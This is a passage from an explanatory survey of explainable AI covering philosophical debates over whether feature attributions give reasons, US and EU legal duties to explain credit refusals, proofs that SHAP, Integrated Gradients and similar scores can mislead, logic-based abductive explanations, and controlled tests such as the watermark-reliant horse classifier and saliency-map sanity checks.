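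A ranked list of features fails the same test. In the two-feature credit model, inquiries count more heavily against people with a short history, and SHAP gives the refused applicant 2.05 for the history and 1.05 for the inquiries. SHAP gives this applicant exactly the same scores under a second model, −4 + 0.5125h + 0.35q, in which neither feature affects the weight of the other. An officer could not tell from these scores whether inquiries count equally against everyone in the bank's model or mainly against people with short histories. Baum and colleagues describe LIME's outputs as good starting points for extracting reason explanations, but not yet as reason explanations themselves. They propose building a simpler system that behaves like the original for similar cases and to which people can properly attribute reasons. They leave to later research how to build such a system and how to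 choose the few reasons worth mentioning.

### Graff's argument against it

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) replies to both defences. Theories of reason explanation fall into two main families, and Graff argues that XAI fits neither.

Causal and dispositional theories locate the reason in a state of the decider, such as a belief or a tendency to act, that leads to the decision. To be a motivating reason, the state must also involve a normative attitude, in which the decider treats the consideration as favouring the decision. Graff finds it unclear how the causal states of a black-box model could ground such an attitude. Flour on a kitchen scale raises the reading, but the scale doesn't treat the flour as favouring a higher reading. Inquiries raise the credit network's output through a longer chain of sums, and it is hard to see where in that chain the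 attitude would arise.

Defenders can reply that the attitude is unnecessary, since Baum and colleagues require only a functional role. But if any influence on an output is enough, the scale has reasons too, and "reason" becomes another word for "cause". Defenders could require more structure, such as considerations that strengthen or cancel one another. The credit model has a little of that structure, but unlike the loan officer, it can't withdraw a reason. An officer who learns that the three inquiries concerned one car loan can see that they no longer suggest hardship. The model can't make that correction unless the bank adds the purpose of each inquiry to its inputs and retrains it.

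*The Reasons of AI Systems*, by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, defends the practice from a different premise, that we use AI systems because they work so well for us. Usefulness alone doesn't separate the credit network from a pocket calculator, so the argument needs a further premise about how the system succeeds. Still, the "unclear how" challenge doesn't prove impossibility, though it is convincing for a network with a thousand weights. For much larger systems, including language models that state reasons in words, the answer may depend on what researchers find inside them.

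On interpretive theories, a reason explanation shows the decision in a good light from the decider's own point of view, rather than identifying a state inside the decider. Graff infers that whoever gives the explanation must be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decider saw things that way, and that the decider must have concerns and beliefs we can recognise. We can ask the loan officer why inquiries matter (they suggest a shortage of cash) and why that matters (the bank wants its money back). For the network, the most we can say in answer to the first question is that past customers with many inquiries defaulted more often, and the second has no answer because the network doesn't want the money back.

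Zerilli would answer that the network's goal is to assign risk scores, and that we can predict what it will do from its goal and beliefs together. But Zerilli concedes that such goals are "somewhat trivial" compared with the network's rich set of beliefs, and that explanations that don't mention beliefs or desires are just as good if they are equally brief and accurate. The rule that adds missing years to inquiries is such an explanation, and calling it the credit model's belief would not make it more accurate.

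One could also reply to Graff that the relevant concerns are the bank's. The bank chose default as the target because it wants repayment, and the network learned to use inquiries because they helped it predict default. This answers both questions about why inquiries matter. The drawback is that the reasons then belong to the bank, and the list of features becomes evidence of the bank's lending policy. This seems a more promising way to keep calling the features reasons, though it covers only those that someone at the bank has examined and is prepared to defend.

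In the 2026 dissertation *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff argues that current AI systems have no moral reasons because they don't share our "form of life", a phrase from Wittgenstein. Graff allows that, in limited domains, a system might still respond to the morally relevant features of a situation. By analogy, a well-tested credit model could refuse mostly people who will struggle to repay, without treating anything as a reason to refuse them. Graff concludes that XAI outputs are better understood as another kind of explanation, such as a causal one, and warns that calling them reasons creates false expectations and possibly over-reliance. Experiments would be needed to show whether the word has that effect on users.

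### Classifying, explaining and justifying

Durán (2021), in *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)*, doubts that much of XAI offers explanations at all. Writing about medicine, Durán objects that people have long mistaken classifications for explanations. Labelling a tumour "malignant", for example, classifies it without explaining it. A scientific explanation has three components: the thing to be explained, the thing that explains it, and a relation between them.

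The objection applies to some XAI outputs as well. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) describe a black-box model that refuses a loan to a man called Steve. They write that LIME's simple formula would refuse him too, but that it is not clear how this constitutes an explanation. By itself, the formula's result is a second classification that agrees with the first. But if someone changes Steve's income, reruns the original model and finds that the decision changes as the formula predicts, then the formula describes what the model's output depends on. Describing that kind of dependence is the core of Woodward's account of explanation.

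Babic and colleagues would ask for justification instead of explanation. In their view, explaining a decision requires motivating reasons, which post-hoc methods are supposed to provide but cannot, while justifying it requires only normative ones. They give the example of an appeals judge, who doesn't try to uncover the trial judge's motives and checks only whether the stated reasons are sound. Doctors likewise prescribe paracetamol without fully knowing how it works, because it passed trials and regulators approved it. Transparency doesn't guarantee trust. An organ-allocation program that marks patients down for driving a red sports car would be untrustworthy even if it were easy to understand. The example also shows that justification can't entirely replace explanation, because people can't object to this criterion until someone discovers that the program uses it.

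### Koskinen and Peters on public justification in science

Scientists also owe one another reasons. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, explains that collective research depends on trust because no researcher can check everything that colleagues do. Unlike an instrument we merely rely on, a colleague we trust can betray us. Scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand if a trustworthy person understands it and takes responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that nobody can do this for an opaque AI system. Researchers' minds are also opaque, but this is less of a problem because researchers justify their claims in public, where others can scrutinise them.

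Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, denies that there is such a contrast. Peters points out that researchers don't have full access to their own thinking either, so the reasons they publish may be rationalisations. Scientists accept these reasons if they are plausible, consistent and in line with the data. Peters also argues that responsibility doesn't require full understanding, since parents answer for the damage done by a three-year-old, whose brain is far more complex than any AI system.

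Koskinen replied that somebody must be able to describe, on request, the basis of a classification and the criteria for individual cases. In Koskinen's view, XAI doesn't offer "even the theoretical possibility" of checking whether a system's classifications are morally and socially acceptable. In a second response, *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. When asked to justify the diagnosis, she points to amyloid plaques in a particular region, says she trained on thousands of patients' scans, and cites her record of accurate diagnoses. If that is enough, an AI system could in principle match it with a saliency map, a description of its training and its accuracy figures.

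Peters also lists ways to check whether the highlighted features affected the output. Developers can mask the features and see whether performance drops, alter them one at a time, add noise to see whether the explanation stays stable, or compare several XAI methods. Masking and altering test the features' effect more directly because they change the model's inputs. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence, since LIME and SHAP can share a flaw.

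Peters seems right that Koskinen asks too much if she wants a guarantee that only relevant features played a part, because no human expert could give one. But the neuroradiologist's answer works partly because her colleagues already know that plaques are associated with Alzheimer's, so pointing at them links the scan to the disease. A heat map over the same plaques would rely on the same knowledge. If it instead highlighted tissue that no one has connected with the disease, the only support for the diagnosis would be the system's training and accuracy, which are grounds for trusting the system in general and would be the same for every scan. XAI can therefore contribute to a public justification where experts already understand why a feature matters. It contributes much less where the model has found something new, which is often what scientists wanted the model to do.

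### What the law requires

*AI Explainability Reconstructed* (2023), a law article, lists due process, accountability, legitimacy and guidance among the purposes of legal duties to give reasons. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the moral motives for a right to explanation require something that is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. The legal duties that lenders face are less demanding.

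In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to state the specific principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But under the regulation's official commentary, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to creditworthiness. These are explanatory reasons, and the lender doesn't have to show that they are good reasons for the refusal.

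A short ranked list can therefore satisfy the US rule if it is faithful to the model and specific enough. The commentary suggests giving no more than four reasons but doesn't prescribe a method for choosing them. A lender may compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average of all applicants. Because these baselines differ, two lawful letters could give the same person different main reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is in charge of the regulation, stated in circulars of 2022 and 2023 that complex algorithms don't excuse vague reasons, and that ticking the nearest item on a sample form is not enough if it doesn't reflect the real reason. The circulars are only guidance, but the duty is in the statute and the regulation and remains in force.

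EU law instead entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, a phrase that appears only in the regulation's non-binding preamble. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that it does, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit standing too weak. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard, but it could be enough to say how far different data would have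 changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

"Credit history, then inquiries" would probably fall short of what the Court described, because a ranking doesn't show what would have happened with other data. Adding the SHAP scores would hardly help, since few applicants can interpret 1.05 units of log odds. The counterfactual that two inquiries would have been few enough comes much closer.

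Kolarova and Schmude (2025) observe in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people ask both how a system produced an outcome and why the outcome is right. Neither the US letter nor the EU explanation has to justify the outcome. The applicant with the car loan would learn from either one that inquiries mattered, which is enough to dispute whether they should have. Under the GDPR, the applicant can contest a fully automated refusal and have a person review it. That person will have to decide whether three inquiries for one car loan are a sign of hardship, which the feature scores don't show.

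## Mathematical proofs: what importance scores cannot tell us

People tend to infer more from an importance score than its formula supports. If a feature scores high, they assume that it is related to the target, that changing it would move the output in the direction of the score's sign, and that it mattered more to the prediction than lower-scoring features. Researchers have proved that each of these inferences can fail, even when the scores are exact and the models are small enough to check by hand.

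### A useful feature that is unrelated to the target

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example from medicine. Suppose that a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so the same high reading is stronger evidence of the disease in a 40-year-old than in a 70-year-old. A good model therefore subtracts the normal blood pressure for the patient's age from the reading. It needs age as an input, even though age alone doesn't help predict who has the disease. Age is a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the target but helps a model remove noise from another feature.

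*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out what common explanation methods do with such a feature. In its example, the target y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, is y plus noise. The second, x₂, is only noise, so its distribution is the same for both values of y. The two noise terms have variances s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5 and a correlation of c = 0.8.

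The best possible classifier for this problem is linear. It predicts +1 whenever the following sum is positive:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = α, w₂ = −α · c · s₁/s₂ and α = 1/√(1 + (c · s₁/s₂)²)

Here c · s₁/s₂ is 0.8 × √(0.8/0.5), or about 1.01, so the weights are 0.70 for x₁ and −0.71 for x₂. The factor α only sets the scale. In effect, the classifier estimates the noise in x₁ as 1.01 times x₂ and subtracts it. This reduces the variance of the noise from 0.8 to 0.29 and raises accuracy from about 87% with x₁ alone to about 97%. A classifier that uses only x₂ cannot do better than chance.

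Take a case with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 1.2. The first feature alone would suggest +1. But the second implies that x₁ contains about 1.2 units of noise, so f comes out at −0.43 and the classifier predicts −1. These are the explanations that the definitions of the methods yield for this case, with zero, the average of both features, as the baseline:

| Method | x₁ (informative) | x₂ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
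| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP | 0.42 | −0.85 |
| Observational SHAP | 0.00 | −0.43 |
| Counterfactual: smallest change that reaches the boundary | raise by 0.30 | lower by 0.31 |

LIME's weights are roughly proportional to the gradient, so it also gives x₂ slightly more weight than x₁. The observational version of SHAP produces the oddest result. It gives the uninformative x₂ a large score, even though it fills in absent features from similar cases. When x₂ comes first in the order, it gets no credit. But when x₁ comes first, the expected output is 0.44, and adding x₂ moves it to −0.43. Half of that drop becomes the score of x₂. The two contributions of x₁ are 0.44 and −0.43, which almost cancel, so the only informative feature gets a score near zero.

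### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues turn the problem into a requirement that they call the statistical association property. A method has the property if a feature that it marks as important (with a score that differs significantly from zero) is always statistically associated with the target. Haufe and colleagues list the methods for which they or others have shown a violation:

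- gradients, Integrated Gradients and LIME
- Shapley values, including both versions of SHAP, although other ways of defining an absent feature can avoid the problem
- counterfactual explanations
- layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition, which pass the output back through the network layer by layer
- permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and measures the loss of accuracy
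- partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies
- pixel flipping, which removes the highlighted inputs and measures how much worse the model performs

Researchers also use pixel flipping as a test of faithfulness. In the example, dropping x₂ cuts accuracy from 97% to 87%, so an explanation that highlights x₂ passes the test. If faithfulness concerns only the model, the explanation should pass, but then passing such a test is no evidence that the highlighted feature is related to the target.

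Looking only at the top scores doesn't help either, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative feature's, as Wilming and colleagues point out. With the same correlation of 0.8, this happens if the noise in x₁ has three times the standard deviation of the noise in x₂. Even a transparent model can mislead in this way. This one has only two weights, which anyone can read, and a lender's additive scorecard can have the same problem.

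A method that uses only the model and the case lacks information about the data. Suppose a second dataset has independent noises with a variance of 1, x₁ averages 0.70 when y is +1 and −0.70 when y is −1, and x₂ averages −0.71 and 0.71. The best classifier has the same weights as before, but x₂ is about as informative as x₁. The method has to give x₂ the same score in both datasets, so it will either give x₂ importance in the first, where it is unrelated to the target, or give it none in the second, where it is informative. A few methods that use the correlations in the training data give the suppressor a score of exactly zero.

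### The reply that the model does use the suppressor

An obvious reply is that the classifier uses x₂, so an explanation should show that it does. Chen and colleagues don't discuss suppressors, but their case for scores that are "true to the model" applies here. They favour interventional SHAP for borrowers refused a loan partly because it satisfies the dummy axiom, which gives a feature a score of zero if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other features have. Changing x₂ does change the output. If a method gave x₂ a score of zero and a developer deleted it as unused, the model would make four times as many errors.

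Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs a list of the features the model uses. But they question what "using a feature" means. In their simplest example, x₁ = y − x₂, and the best model adds the two features, so x₂ cancels and the output equals y. Both weights are 1, yet the output is statistically independent of x₂.

The two sides are talking about different changes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that normal blood pressure is 100 plus half a point for each year of age, and the model's risk score is the patient's excess over normal. A 40-year-old with a pressure of 150 is 30 points above the normal value of 120. If a clerk changes only the age in the file to 70, the normal value becomes 135 and the risk score drops to 15. But if the patient actually reaches 70 and their pressure rises at the normal rate, it will be 165 and the risk score will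 still be 30. Editing the age alone changes the score, but growing older does not, because the patient's blood pressure rises too.

In the example of Wilming and colleagues, the same cancellation holds on average. Cases whose x₂ is one unit higher have an x₁ that averages 1.01 units higher, and 0.70 × 1.01 − 0.71 rounds to zero.

Chen and colleagues are therefore right about edits to a single input. If the hospital entered the patient's age wrongly, the error affects the prediction, and a score that hid this would describe the model badly. Haufe and colleagues are right that the same score doesn't show that age is a risk factor. Their hiring example is harder for the "true to the model" side because it concerns the model itself. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be using a link between sex and job performance in the training data, or it may be removing sex-related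 variation from another feature, which makes its output less dependent on sex. A regulator would want to treat these two models very differently, but a non-zero score doesn't show which is which.

The association property also has a weakness, because it considers one feature at a time. Suppose a disease occurs when a person has exactly one of two gene variants, and half the population carries each variant independently. People with the first variant get the disease half the time, and so do people without it. The same is true of the second variant. Neither variant is associated with the disease by itself, so a method with the property cannot mark either as important, even though together they determine who gets the disease. Haufe and colleagues list discovering complex genetic interactions as one purpose of explanations and call the property necessary for such purposes, but it would rule out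 the right answer for a pure interaction like this one. Wilming and colleagues say their analysis does not cover interacting features. The property is a good test of whether a highlighted feature is informative by itself, but it is too narrow to define importance in general.

Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the conflict, at least in simple cases, by rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying factors. The interventional and observational versions of SHAP agree when the features are independent. For blood pressure, the model would be given how far a patient's reading is above the normal value for their age. It would then no longer need age as a separate input.

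### Scores that point the wrong way

The refused loan applicant from the earlier sections got a score of 2.05 for a short credit history. It is tempting to infer that a slightly longer history would lower the predicted risk, and in that credit model it would. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this kind of inference isn't safe in general. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

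- **Completeness:** the scores of all features add up to the output for the case minus the average output over the baseline, as they did in the credit example.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The name "linearity" refers to the method, and the model itself can be as curved as one likes.

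A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let f(x) = 0.8x² − x, and let the case be x = 1. The baseline consists of two equally likely values, plus and minus √0.6, or about ±0.77. With only one feature, completeness fixes the score:

- output for the case: f(1) = 0.8 − 1 = −0.2
- average output over the baseline: 0.8 × 0.6 − 0 = 0.48
- score: −0.2 − 0.48 = −0.68
- slope at the case: f′(1) = 1.6 − 1 = +0.6

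Raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from −0.20 to −0.13, although someone who sees the score of −0.68 would expect the output to fall. The score is a correct comparison between the case and the baseline. But the baseline average is high mainly because the output is 1.25 at x = −0.77, which has no bearing on how the output changes just above x = 1.

The score and the slope often have opposite signs for other numbers too. If we replace 0.8 with a number a drawn from a standard normal distribution, then with this baseline the signs are opposite whenever a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for similar families of simple curves, the sign is wrong in between 25% and 50% of draws.

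### How the proof works

For the general proof, we choose a feature, a small neighbourhood around its value in the case, and any behaviour within that neighbourhood, such as rising, falling or flat. We also choose any score, such as zero. We then construct a model that depends only on this feature. Within the neighbourhood the model behaves as chosen, and outside it the model continues as a straight line whose slope is not yet fixed.

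Linearity means that the other features don't affect this feature's score. The score is then, by completeness, the output for the case minus the average output over the baseline. Tilting the outer line changes that average but leaves the model the same inside the neighbourhood, so one can tilt it until the score equals the chosen number. A model that rises in the neighbourhood and one that falls there can therefore both get a score of zero, and anyone who sees only the score has to judge them the same way.

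Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on tests that use the scores to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". A test's sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which it is right under each hypothesis. For complete and linear methods, the sensitivity and specificity that a test can guarantee add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves, with 0.5 for each.

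The theorem needs only mild assumptions. The feature must vary continuously around the case, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood, since otherwise tilting the line would have no effect. The type of model must also be flexible enough to include the models constructed in the proof. Ordinary networks of reasonable size qualify, because the most common kind of unit makes them piecewise linear. Linear models are not flexible enough, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

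The theorem is also a worst-case result. The guaranteed rates have to hold for every model of the given type, including ones no bank would train, so the theorem doesn't show how often scores mislead in practice. It also stops applying if one restricts the models enough. For example, a lender could force the predicted risk to rise with every inquiry. A reader who assumed that fewer inquiries mean a lower risk would then be right, but they could learn this from the lender's constraint without the score.

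SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem concerns what their users can't infer as a consequence. The survey by Sarpong and Commey describes a different kind of result, a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### Trained networks, and the remedy of asking the model

To see whether the problem arises outside worst cases, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables, such as records of credit approvals, and three were collections of images, such as handwritten digits. For 20 test cases per network, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether someone could tell from the scores if the output rises when the feature rises, and if the output is unusually sensitive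 to the feature. Someone would need to know the second to find out whether a network relies on a watermark.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on almost every task. LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the images. The image result probably matters less to people who use saliency maps, because each feature was a single pixel and people look at whole regions. The tabular results are more worrying, because a lender who tells an applicant which entry to improve is relying on an answer to the first question.

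The mathematics is consistent with gradients performing better. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for sufficiently small changes, the gradient always reveals whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods don't always do so. Where the function is flat, the gradient is zero, which correctly indicates that a small change would make no difference, although the inventors of Integrated Gradients saw this as a flaw. Gradients are no use for larger changes, so for those Bilodeau and colleagues recommend simply changing the input, running the model again and comparing the outputs.

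They also proved that this works if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Trying random values of a feature and reporting an effect only after seeing one produces no false alarms, and each try shrinks the chance of missing a real effect by a constant factor. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels of a watermark by 5% affects the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs detect such an effect over 90% of the time. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the method is impractical for whole images. A specific question about one entry in a credit file takes very little computation. Running the credit model once more with two inquiries instead of three is enough to tell the applicant that the bank would then accept, which no importance score could guarantee.

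Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a medical study that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion for cancer trials had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it needs a feature that varies by degrees, and a criterion is either in force or not. But Shapley values can also mislead when every feature is yes or no.

### Irrelevant features with the highest score

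Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, demonstrate this with a small decision tree that has four yes-or-no features. We can restate its rule using an invented lender, who sends an application to a human reviewer if the applicant is a new customer and exactly one of three required documents is missing. One applicant is a new customer with no documents missing, and we want to explain why the application doesn't go to a reviewer.

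No documents are missing, so the application would skip the reviewer whether or not the customer was new. But the exact Shapley values are 0.1719 for being a new customer and −0.1198 for each of the three documents, so being new gets the largest score even though it made no difference.

This happens because Shapley values average over situations in which the other features are still unknown. Three of the 16 possible combinations of the four features lead to a review, so the starting probability is 3/16. Learning that the applicant is a new customer raises it to 3/8, but this effect disappears once the documents are known. The dummy axiom doesn't rule this out, because the rule does use the customer's status for other applicants.

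The customer's status neither helps to produce the outcome nor could change it. Marques-Silva and Huang therefore reject the defence that the score's positive sign shows that being new pushed towards a review but was outweighed by the documents. They also find cases in which an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one even though both scores have the same sign.

They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible set of features that guarantees the prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. To see how common the mismatch is, they checked all 65,534 functions of four yes-or-no features that don't always give the same output, with all 16 inputs for each. They report the share of functions with at least one problem case. Dividing their counts by the total number of cases gives a milder picture:

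| Problem | Functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature gets a score of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score of all | 1.9% | 0.16% |

The calculation treats all inputs as equally likely and counts all functions equally. Neither assumption fits models trained on real data. A companion paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that the reversal can also occur with more than four features. In another, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva looked for the reversal in models of several datasets. They found many cases, but less cause for concern in a dataset where nearly every feature was relevant. They also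 found little or no correlation between exact Shapley values and the SHAP software's approximations.

Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that the use of Shapley values for explanation is "fundamentally flawed", but their proof supports a narrower claim, that the ranking doesn't follow relevance as they define it. A score of 0.17 for being a new customer is fine for an analyst who wants to know how each fact shifts an estimate while the others are unknown, but an applicant who asks whether an existing customer would have had a different outcome has good reason to object to it. People who read a list of "main reasons" tend to ask the applicant's question, so the result is a serious objection to using Shapley values for such lists.

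### Explanations with a guarantee

Marques-Silva and Huang prefer an alternative from logic. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set is irreducible, meaning that removing any feature from it would lose the guarantee. For the application that skipped the reviewer, the set consists of the three documents. A contrastive explanation answers "why not?" with an irreducible set of features that could change the prediction if they alone changed. In this example, each document is such a set by itself. Every abductive explanation contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation.

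To find an abductive explanation, a program starts with all features fixed at their actual values. It then frees them one at a time, each time using a solver for logical or numerical constraints to check whether any combination of values for the freed features would change the prediction. If so, it fixes the feature it just freed.

In the two-feature credit model, suppose that the missing years of history and the inquiries can each range from zero to six. For the refused applicant, the program cannot free either feature, because the bank would accept the applicant if either one dropped to zero, so the explanation must include both. For an accepted applicant with no missing years and three inquiries, the history alone is enough, because even six inquiries would raise the default probability to only 5.7%.

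These explanations come with a proof instead of a score, but the solver calls they require take a lot of computation, according to *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025). This is because the underlying problems are generally NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large instance quickly. For images, the result is also a set of individual pixels, which is hard for a person to interpret.

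Recent work has mostly tried to cut the computing time. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) and *Slice and Explain* (2026) both still remove features one at a time but try to make this more practical for neural networks. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) instead frees many pixels at once. Testing the pixels separately would be risky, because two pixels that are harmless alone may change the prediction together. FAME therefore calculates an upper limit on the batch's joint effect and frees the batch only if that limit is too small to change the prediction. The limit can overestimate the effect, so FAME may keep some pixels that an exact solver would discard.

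On a network that classifies traffic signs, the best earlier program, VeriX+, took 185 seconds per image and kept 338 pixels on average. FAME took 7.4 seconds and kept 322, but without a proof that all of them were necessary. Adding that proof raised the time to 138 seconds. On a small network for handwritten digits, FAME with the added proof kept 224 of the 784 pixels, compared with 280 for VeriX+, in about the same 14 seconds. On a second traffic-sign network, it kept more pixels than VeriX+ (333 compared with 313), although Boumazouza and colleagues describe their explanations as consistently smaller. They also produced explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, and believe they were the first to do so, though the ResNet they used is still tiny next to current AI systems.

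The guarantee for images is much weaker than the one for the credit model, where the inquiries could take any value in their range. For the digits, each pixel outside the explanation may change by at most 0.05 on a brightness scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, and for the traffic signs by at most 0.01. Fixing the 224 pixels therefore guarantees that the network will still classify the image as a seven if the other pixels become slightly lighter or darker, but not if someone draws a line across the picture.

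A single prediction can also have several correct abductive explanations. If an applicant's income and debts would each be enough on their own to rule out a loan, the refusal letter could cite either. The proof shows that the cited features are sufficient, but the lender still chooses which set to cite, much as it chooses the baseline for a Shapley value.

Logic-based explanations can still include suppressors. In the case with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 1.2, the classifier's prediction of −1 can change if either feature varies over its usual range. The only abductive explanation therefore contains both features, including the suppressor, which is unrelated to the target.

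## Controlled tests with a known right answer

Proofs show that exact scores can mislead, but not how often they mislead for the networks people train in practice. To measure that, researchers must compare explanations with the correct answer, which nobody knows for most models. In the best-known case of a heat map exposing a shortcut, the researchers edited photographs to overcome this problem.

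### The horse classifier

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse was reading small cues in the questioner's posture.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a similar case in image recognition. They compared a neural network with an older kind of model, a Fisher vector classifier. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses very accurately. The researchers drew heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a model's output back to the pixels.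 The network's map covered the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's map centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a photographer's watermark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the PASCAL competition's organisers and entrants had overlooked the watermarks for years.

Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the finding by editing the pictures. Cutting out the watermark greatly reduced the Fisher vector classifier's confidence that the picture showed a horse, but hardly affected the network. Pasting the watermark onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits proved that the classifier relied on the watermark, whereas the heat map had only suggested where to look.

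Since nobody can inspect thousands of heat maps by eye, the researchers also wrote a program that groups similar maps. It found four strategies in the horse maps, two of which relied on the watermark. It also found a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when checking the maps by hand. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make pictures square, which was usually plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

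### Maps of networks with random weights

If a heat map shows what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrawing the maps after each step. The plain gradient maps changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random.

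A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the wrong answers and could only guess on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as it might for a network that could recognise digits.

With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomization, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. Someone who looked only at the size of the scores would think the explanation had held up. The outline remains because the formula multiplies the slopes by the difference between the picture and the baseline, which keeps the picture visible even when the slopes are random. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces strikingly similar pictures without using any model.

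Later work complicated the findings on individual methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted that object in a trained network, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. When a picture instead shows a single bird in the middle, almost any map will highlight the bird. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports the original study's finding that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomization.

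A randomization test can show that a method is unsuitable for debugging a model, but passing the test is weak evidence that the method's explanations are right. This is because a map that depends on the model's weights may still highlight the wrong features.

### Making an answer key

Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may use a statistical pattern no human has noticed. An expert asked to mark the correct regions of real images would miss that pattern and so reject a correct explanation. Researchers therefore make their own data, so that they know which features predict the label.

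*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes two possible answer keys. One lists the features that determine the label in the data, and the other lists the features that influence the model's output. The two differ whenever a model learns a shortcut. *GridVQA-X* (2026), a test for models that answer questions about pictures, gives the example of an explanation that highlights the words "left of". The explanation may be faithful, or the model may have ignored those words and guessed from a shortcut. The test therefore adds distracting objects to the pictures so that spatial shortcuts no longer work.

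Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, used the first kind of key. They generated tiny images of 8 × 8 pixels by the formula

x = λ₁ · a · y + λ₂ · d · ρ + λ₃ · η

Here y is the label (+1 or −1), a is a fixed pattern in the left half of the image, d is a second pattern across the top, ρ is a random number unrelated to the label, and η is noise. The λs set the strength of each part. Only the left half contains information about the label. The top right corner is a suppressor because a classifier can use it to cancel the interference from d in the top left.

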